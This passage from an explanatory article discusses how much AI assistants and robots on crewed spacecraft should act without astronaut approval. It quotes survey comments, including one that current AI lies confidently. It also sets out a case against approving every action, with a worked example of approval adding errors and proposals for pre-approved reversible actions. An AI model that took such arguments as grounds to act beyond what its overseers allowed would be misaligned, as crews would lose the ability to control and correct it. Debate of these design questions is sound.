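The written comments were more divided. One person argued that a human crewmate who lied as confidently as current AI would lose their place on the flight. An engineer with experience of old ships worried that people would stop learning how the equipment worked. But another respondent would be more comfortable with a system that had outperformed humans in tests, even if it could not explain every decision. A respondent who worked at an AI company said the acceptable risk should depend on whether a person could step in before a wrong action did harm.

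The developers mostly promise to leave decisions with people. TechRadar quotes Kelly saying that the new robot would work under the astronauts' "direct supervision and command". In NASA's *Reliable Robots*, Shaun Azimi, who leads a robotics team in Houston, says the team is not trying to replace human explorers. But NASA also wants machines that need less attention. NASA (2025) writes that robots like Astrobee, which flies around inside the station, could one day do routine maintenance without people continuously operating them. The two aims are compatible if a person sets the task and the robot does it alone, but the person would then see much less of the work.

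### The case against waiting for approval

A rule that a person must approve every action could endanger a crew, because its members may be asleep, injured or busy. If the medical officer is the patient, someone with less training has to approve the treatment, and may have little besides the assistant's advice on which to base the decision.

Spacecraft software already responds to the fastest emergencies without human approval, as the station's did when it stopped the fans in 2015. This does not strengthen the case for letting a language model do the same, because AMAIA's model takes 8 to 12 seconds to handle a request with several steps, while a conventional program can respond almost at once and engineers can test it much more thoroughly.

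The harder cases arise when a crew has only a few minutes, enough time to press a button but not to work through the data. By the seventh month of a voyage, software could have tracked every reading since launch, while the astronaut on duty might not have thought about the cooling loop for weeks. Bainbridge's objection applies here, because a person with less information than the software is badly placed to judge it.

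Having an astronaut approve the software's diagnoses can cause mistakes as well as prevent them. Suppose the software makes 1,000 diagnoses, 20 of them wrong. The astronaut catches 12 of those but also rejects 3% of the correct ones, or about 29. If every rejection of a correct diagnosis leads to the wrong repair, the total rises from 20 mistakes to about 37. If a rejection only leads to a second look, the crew loses some time but avoids 12 mistakes. Approval is therefore most useful when there is time for a second look.

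This argument depends on the software being right far more often than the person who approves its actions, and none of these assistants has been shown to be. One compromise, used in the October 2026 triage design by Lopez-Francos and colleagues, is to approve some actions in advance, such as those that are easy to reverse. An assistant might start a second scrubber while the crew slept, then wake someone if the carbon dioxide level kept rising.

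Other decisions depend on more than knowledge of the ship. Anderson gives the example of software that avoids a piece of debris by choosing a path that adds several months to the journey. The software might calculate the path perfectly, but the crew would have to endure a longer trip, smaller food reserves and extra radiation. Anderson wants the software to present several options with their risks and let the crew choose.
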